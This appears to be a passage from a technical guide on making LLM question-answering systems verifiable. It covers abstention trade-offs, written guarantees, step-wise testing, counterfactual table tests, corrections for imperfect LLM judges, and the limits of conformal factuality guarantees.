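| Design | Example of a question it cannot answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Quotations only | "Which region had higher revenue?", when each region has its own report | Neither report contains a sentence that compares them |
| Database query | "Why did refunds rise in the North?" | The table records amounts and no reasons |
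| Approved metrics or query templates | "What share of gross sales did customers get back?" | Nobody has defined that measure yet |
| Logic solver | "Did managers apply the refund rule fairly?" | "Fairly" has no formal definition |
| Plan fixed before the data arrives | "Read Ada Lind's message and do what it asks" | The necessary steps depend on the message |

Quotation-only systems lose the most when an answer has to combine sources. They can display "Revenue in the North rose to 150" beside a sentence giving the South's revenue as 90, and the reader can compare the two. With forty regions, the reader would have to do most of the comparing. These systems also have nothing to quote when the right answer is that the documents do not mention something. They can report that their search found no passage, but the search may have missed one.

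Checks reduce coverage further because they reject good answers along with bad ones. FOL-Proof, for example, rejected many faithful translations. A designer can add a less restricted system for questions that the strict one does not answer. The guarantee then covers only the strict system's answers, so the interface has to mark the others clearly as not guaranteed.

### When declining is worth it

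Suppose two systems receive the same 1,000 questions. System A answers all of them, 900 correctly and 100 wrongly. System B answers 600, of which 594 are right and 6 are wrong, and declines 400. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs *c* points and declining earns nothing, the scores are:

A = 900 − 100*c*
B = 594 − 6*c*

B is better when 94*c* > 306, which means when *c* exceeds about 3.3:

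| Penalty for a wrong answer | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 594 |
| 1 | 800 | 588 |
| 3.3 | 570 | 574 |
| 10 | −100 | 534 |

For someone browsing for ideas, a wrong answer may waste little more than the time spent reading it, so A is the better choice. If a wrong figure could end up in a financial filing, the penalty is probably far above 3.3. By the same arithmetic, FOL-Proof's check on the ProofWriter questions is worthwhile when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 3.8 times the reward for a right one.

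Declined questions are rarely worth exactly nothing. If each is worth *v* points, B is better when:

*c* > (306 − 400*v*) / 94

If a declined question wastes the user's time, so that *v* = −0.5, the threshold rises to about 5.4. If a colleague answers the declined question correctly, and the result is worth 0.8 points after subtracting the value of the colleague's time, B is better even when wrong answers carry no extra penalty.

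B's 99% accuracy may also come from declining the hard questions. If A answers 590 of B's 600 questions correctly, most of B's advantage comes from which questions it answers, and A could be nearly as accurate by declining the other 400. A fair comparison therefore requires A's results on the questions B answered.

Answering a question is better than declining if the probability *p* of a correct answer is greater than *c* / (1 + *c*), where *c* is the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 3.3, *p* has to exceed about 77%, and with a penalty of 10, about 91%. The rule is useful only if the system can estimate *p* reliably.

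### Speed

Masking adds work at every token, but the delay can be small. In Ray's calendar test, a request took 1.69 seconds with masking and 1.63 without. Nguyen and colleagues note that the extra work grows with the complexity of the constraint, and that a JSON answer with a reasoning field requires it throughout the text. Constraining only the final answer avoids most of this work.

Compiling the schema before the first token also takes time, but the software can store the result, so a schema that never changes needs to be compiled only once. Some designs need a new grammar for each request because the permitted values depend on the source, such as the paths from one item in a knowledge graph. A speed test that reuses a single schema won't include the delay from this repeated compiling. Splitting a large form into several requests to stay within a provider's limits also adds waiting time.

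Remedies for lost accuracy often take longer than the masking itself:

| Method | Text generated, compared with one constrained pass | Other cost |
|---|---|---|
| Switching to the grammar at a trigger token | Fewer than 15 extra tokens in Nguyen and colleagues' tests | The model has to reach the trigger |
| Two-pass generation | About twice as much | A second request |
| Beam search with three partial answers | About three times as much | More memory |
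| Sampling ten candidates and weighting them | About ten times as much | Software to score the candidates |
| GrammarRL | The same | Training, repeated for each new grammar |

### The work of keeping restrictions up to date

Someone has to maintain every schema, template and rule. If the company adds a column for discounts to the sales table, software can regenerate the list of permitted column names, but a person still has to decide whether net sales should subtract discounts, then update the metric definition, the query templates and the sentences that report the result. Until then, the system will keep giving well-formed answers based on the old definition.

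Cesario (2026), in *Language Models Need Some Space*, found that rules that reject too many valid programs can significantly impair a model's ability to write code that does what the user wants. Logging every declined question and rejected output helps a team find rules that are too strict.

A new model can change the results even if the grammar stays the same, as the collapse of gpt-5.4-nano under XML shows. An unannounced change by the provider can too, if Fan's explanation for Sonnet's lower scores is right. Teams need to repeat their accuracy tests each time they change models and at regular intervals in between.

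## Testing a system and stating what it guarantees

Before a team tests a system, it should know which properties the design enforces and which it can only estimate by testing. A written guarantee makes this division explicit. A small sample or an unreliable judge can make the test results look better than they are.

### Writing the guarantee

*Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) gives a good example of how to state what a system guarantees. Its system, EG-VAR, answers questions about tables. It labels an answer as verified only if Lean's kernel accepts a proof that starts from values a tool has read from the table, and it abstains if it finds no valid proof. Ren lists what the label depends on: the kernel, some fixed definitions, the software that runs the tools, and reviewed rules for what the cells in each table mean. The language models count as untrusted, because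 nothing they write can add an assumption to the proof. The label does not guarantee that the formal question matches the English one, that the reviewed rules are correct, or that the system's checks have caught all corrupted data.

A designer can write a similar statement for other systems:

1. Name the property in terms that software can check. "Accurate" is too vague, but "equals gross sales minus refunds in the row shown" is specific enough.
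2. List the outputs that have the property, and say how a reader can recognise them.
3. List the trusted components. For each part of the system, imagine the worst output it could produce. If that output could break the property, the part is trusted.
4. Say what the system does when a check fails.
5. List the steps left to measurement, with the rate, the sample and the date for each.

Suppose the sales assistant's model fills in a form with a metric, a region and a quarter. Software then builds the query, runs it and prints the result from a template. The guarantee could read:

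| Part | Statement for the sales assistant |
|---|---|
| Property | Every figure marked "verified" equals the result of the approved formula for the metric, region and quarter printed beside it, applied to the stated version of the sales table |
| Outputs covered | Sentences that the template prints about gross sales, refunds and net sales, but no text marked "unverified" |
| Trusted components | The metric definitions, the code that builds the query, the database, the template and the code that displays the mark |
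| Behaviour on failure | If the form is invalid, the row is missing, a value is unknown or the query times out, the assistant prints the reason and no figure |
| Left to measurement | How often the form matches what the user meant, how often the assistant declines a question it could have answered, and how often the table is wrong |

The guarantee still holds if the model enters the wrong quarter, because the assistant then prints a verified figure for that quarter.

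Adding more checks after the form would not change this. In *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers*, Kirsch (2026) studies chains of translations between programming languages and formal logics, and grades each chain by its weakest step. One chain starts with a compiler that turns a C program into machine code. No check covers that step, so the verified part of the chain begins at the machine code. By the same rule, the verified part of the sales assistant begins at the completed form.

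Kirsch also points out that some answers come with their own evidence. Suppose a user asks whether any region had refunds above 40 in 2026-Q3. The assistant can support a yes by showing the North's row, which the user can check without trusting the query, but it has no such row to show for a no.

### Testing each step, then the whole

Now suppose that the model writes the final sentence instead of the template. The team can test the three steps separately.

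To test interpretation, the team collects real questions, asks the people who wrote them what they meant, and compares their answers with the model's forms. Two people should agree on each reference answer, because wrong references distort the score, as they did in the text-to-SQL benchmarks. The test set should also include questions that the assistant should decline.

Execution needs ordinary software tests on small tables with known results, including tables with unknown values, missing rows and duplicates. If a test fails, the team should fix the error instead of reporting a failure rate.

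To test wording, the team gives the model results known to be correct, and people check the sentences it writes. This keeps errors from earlier steps out of the count of wording errors.

Sorting real failures by the step where they began helps a team decide what to improve. In *From Textual Columns to Query Plans*, Shahbazi, Maekawa and colleagues (2026) read through their system's failures on questions about single tables. Most began in planning, where the model breaks the question into operations. One plan filtered for "inactive" or "disappeared" where the data said "extinct", and another left out the middle name when the user had asked for a full name.

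Suppose the sales team finds that the form is right for 92% of questions, that execution is exact, and that the model words 98% of correct results correctly. The share of right answers is then:

0.92 × 1 × 0.98 ≈ 0.90

A template would remove the wording errors but raise the total only to 92%, so the team could gain more by improving interpretation. The calculation leaves out the occasional wrong form that happens to produce the right figure.

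Errors also add up when a report uses several answers. If a report relies on five answers, each with a 90% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, all five will be right in about 59% of reports (0.90⁵). But errors are often related. If all five answers depend on the same reading of "second quarter", they may be right or wrong together, and all five could be right in up to 90% of reports. If no report contained more than one error, all five would be right in only 50% of reports.

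The team should then put new questions to the complete system and compare the result with the predicted 90%. A much lower result may mean that the new questions are harder, or that something goes wrong between the steps. For example, the database may return an amount in thousands of dollars while the prompt for the wording step labels it as dollars.

### What zero failures can show

If a system fails at a rate of *p*, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean test, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%. For 300 trials:

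(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01

If a system answers *n* test questions without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is approximately 3/*n*. After 300 questions without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 1%, or 100 wrong answers a month for an assistant that receives 10,000 questions a month. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 questions without a failure.

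The trials must be independent and resemble the questions users will ask. Three hundred rewordings of ten questions provide much less evidence than 300 separate questions.

In Ren's test, EG-VAR answered all 120 table questions correctly when it received a correct formal version of each one. By the bound, this result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.5% on similar questions. When a language model had to write the formal version, Claude Sonnet made mistakes on four of the 120 questions (3.3%) and Claude Opus on two (1.7%). The proof checker cannot catch such mistakes because they occur before the proof begins.

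The value of a clean result also depends on whether the test would have detected a failure. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that an automated judge for assistants that handle transactions recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns. If a judge misses four out of five failures, 300 trials with no failure flagged are compatible with a true failure rate of about 5%. The result gives no upper bound on that rate if nobody has measured how many failures the judge misses.

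### Changing the source to see whether the answer follows

Changing a value in the source shows whether an answer relies on it, as with the cited passages earlier. This kind of check, a counterfactual test, can also include changes that should leave the answer alone:

| Change | Correct behaviour | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The North's refunds for 2026-Q3 go from 45 to 54 | Net sales in the North go from 105 to 96 | The answer comes from memory or an old copy of the table |
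| The South's gross sales for 2026-Q3 go from 90 to 70 | The answer about the North stays the same | The query includes the wrong rows |
| The North's row for 2026-Q3 disappears | The assistant reports that it has no figure | The system fills gaps with invented or remembered values |
| "Calendar" becomes "fiscal" in a question about second-quarter net sales | The answer goes from 110 to 105 | The interpretation step ignores the type of quarter |

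Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, ran a large test of this kind with a football database. They swapped facts that models are likely to know, such as countries' capitals, clubs' stadiums and players' citizenship. They kept the links between tables intact, so every question still had an answer. They wrote 214 questions and asked each about both the original and the altered database, without telling the models which one they had. The models received the relevant rows in the prompt, along with some irrelevant ones, and did not write queries themselves.

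The table gives the share of correct responses for four of the ten models:

| Model | One table: original / altered (%) | Several tables: original / altered (%) | Several tables, with comparisons or dates: original / altered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 98.4 / 100.0 | 94.9 / 88.6 | 94.6 / 89.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 100.0 / 100.0 | 94.9 / 84.8 | 77.0 / 58.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.4 / 96.7 | 89.9 / 69.6 | 66.2 / 55.4 |
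| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 88.5 / 68.9 | 78.5 / 35.4 | 40.5 / 31.1 |

GPT-5.4-Mini lost nothing on simple lookups, 10 points when it had to combine tables, and 19 points on the hardest questions. A team that tested only simple lookups would conclude that the model always follows the table. Most of the models tested were small, and the prompt asked for a short answer without step-by-step reasoning, so the strongest current models may do better.

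A drop in accuracy does not prove that a model fell back on the original fact. Wang and Liu read the explanations and often found real-world knowledge in them, but they did not count how many wrong answers matched the original database. A team should record that count in its own tests. If the refunds change to 54 and the assistant still answers 105, it is probably using an old value. An answer of 99 suggests a different error.

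Giving the model a tool does not ensure that it follows the source. Ren also tested altered tables, in panels of 20 questions. Claude Sonnet followed the altered table in 50% to 80% of cases without tools and in 80% to 90% with them. EG-VAR followed it every time. A perfect score on 20 questions is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%. The design is stronger evidence, because it accepts no answer as verified without a value from the tool.

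A test can also change a value partway through the process, as Somov and colleagues did. In the sales assistant, the team could replace 105 with 96 just before the wording step. If the sentence still contained 105, the error would have to be in the wording step.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Teams often use a language model to judge whether citations support claims, as in the last stage of the claim funnel. The judge makes two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of supported claims that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. If θ is the true share of supported claims, the share that the judge accepts is:

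*p* = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

The first term counts the supported claims it accepts, and the second counts the unsupported claims it accepts by mistake. Solving for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for language models:

θ = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

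Suppose a judge accepts 90% of claims, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. The corrected rate of supported claims is 0.70 / 0.75, or about 93%. Out of 1,000 claims, about 933 are supported. The judge accepts 887 of these and 13 of the 67 unsupported claims, for a total of 900. The true rate is higher than the judged rate because the judge wrongly rejects more claims than it wrongly accepts. The correction does not identify the 13 unsupported claims, so they stay in the answers.

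To estimate sensitivity and specificity, people have to label a sample of claims. The specificity estimate is usually less certain because a good system produces few unsupported claims. If the sample contains 20 unsupported claims and the judge rejects 16, the estimate is 0.80, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.56 to 0.94. The corrected support rate could then be between 90% and 94%, even if the sensitivity and the share of claims the judge accepts were known exactly.

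With fewer labels, the formula can give impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity on one dataset from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

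The correction also assumes that the judge is as reliable on the new claims as on the labeled sample. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 on comparisons that involved AI-written reviews of papers, and also applied these rates to pairs of human reviews. The researchers call the assumption that the rates carry over plausible but untested. A team that changes its answering model should label a new sample, since a judge that works well on short claims may miss unsupported details in long ones.

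### Statistical guarantees for what software cannot enforce

No construction can ensure that every claim in ordinary English has support, but a statistical method called conformal prediction can limit how often unsupported claims appear. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied it to language models. Their method splits an answer into claims, gives each claim a reliability score and removes those below a threshold. The designer chooses an error rate α, and the method promises that at least 1 − α of the filtered answers will contain no unsupported claims. It sets the threshold as follows:

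1. The designer collects *n* calibration questions, and people label every claim in the model's answers as supported or unsupported.
2. For each answer, software finds the lowest threshold that would remove all the unsupported claims.
3. Software sorts these *n* values from lowest to highest and uses the one in position *k*, where *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

For example, nine calibration answers might need thresholds of 0, 0.15, 0.20, 0.31, 0.38, 0.44, 0.52, 0.61 and 0.78. For a target of 80%, *k* is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth value, 0.61. If a new answer states that net sales were $105,000 (score 0.90) because customers returned a faulty product (score 0.45), the software keeps the figure and removes the explanation.

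The guarantee follows from how the thresholds rank. A new answer also has a lowest safe threshold, though nobody knows its value. If the new question comes from the same population as the calibration questions, this threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the *n* + 1 positions among the calibration thresholds. It is therefore no higher than the chosen threshold with probability at least *k*/(*n* + 1), which is 80% in the example. This holds for any model and scoring method, but the software has to remove more good claims when the scoring method is poor.

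Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, with 50 questions from each of three datasets. For short biographies, the share of fully correct answers rose from less than a third to about 80%, but the method removed about half of the claims. For mathematics problems, the share rose by about 15 percentage points, and the method removed only 10% of the claims.

### What the average covers

The guarantee is an average over all questions. Suppose 80% of questions are about sales, and 97.5% of the filtered answers to them are fully supported. If the other 20% are about refunds, and only 60% of those answers are fully supported, the average is 90%. The system meets a 90% target but is unreliable for anyone who asks about refunds. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. In Mohri and Hashimoto's tests, the share of correct answers varied between calibration sets with a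 standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, so a threshold set from one calibration set can miss its target.

An answer with no claims left counts as a success because it contains nothing unsupported, and such answers can make up most of the successes. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026), GPT-4o-mini had a success rate of 97.2% on one set of questions, against a target of 95%, but only 10.8% of its answers had any claims left, and only 78.5% of those were fully supported.

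A newer model did not remove the problem. In Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, GPT-6 Luna decided for itself when to search for more evidence. The results on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, were:

| Target | Answers with at least one claim left (%) | Share of those that were fully supported (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100.0 | 65.3 |
| 80% | 79.3 | 78.1 |
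| 90% | 51.4 | 84.5 |
| 95% | 17.2 | 89.1 |

At the 95% target, users would receive an answer to about one question in six, and 89% of those answers would be fully supported. More answers remained on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, where 51.2% kept at least one claim and 95.6% of those were fully supported. Each test used only 60 questions, split repeatedly into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing. With 30 calibration questions and a 95% target, *k* is 30, so a single bad calibration answer sets the threshold. The model also labelled its own claims, so its labelling mistakes affect both the threshold and the results.

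Later methods make the guarantee more flexible. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) lets the guaranteed level vary with the question, so a system can guarantee less on hard questions instead of deleting most of the answer. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the approach to chains of reasoning. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) proposes an adaptive version, but its basic guarantee still holds only on average across questions.

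### When the questions change or an adversary chooses them

The argument about ranks fails if new questions or answers differ from the calibration set. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) calibrated the filter on claims written by GPT-4 and then used it on answers from smaller models. The share of fully factual answers could fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics problems. A company that replaces its model but keeps the old threshold takes the same risk.

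Chen and colleagues also replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, and the share of fully factual answers dropped sharply. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set brought the share back to the target but left many more answers empty. In practice, a designer would also have to guess how many false claims to expect.

If only the mix of questions changes, a designer can sometimes restore the guarantee by giving more weight to the kinds of calibration questions that have become more common. Reweighting does not help against the attack in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), which exploits a model's tendency to go along with the opinions of others. The attack changes how the model responds without changing the question, so the weights stay the same.

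An adversary may be able to weaken a conformal guarantee just by choosing which questions to ask. In the earlier example, someone who asks only about refunds gets fully supported answers 60% of the time from a system with a 90% guarantee. The guarantee on the sales assistant's verified figures does not weaken this way, because it applies to every figure whatever the user asks. A team that relies on a conformal guarantee should therefore state which population of questions it covers, report how many answers are empty, and recalibrate whenever the model, the prompt or the documents change.
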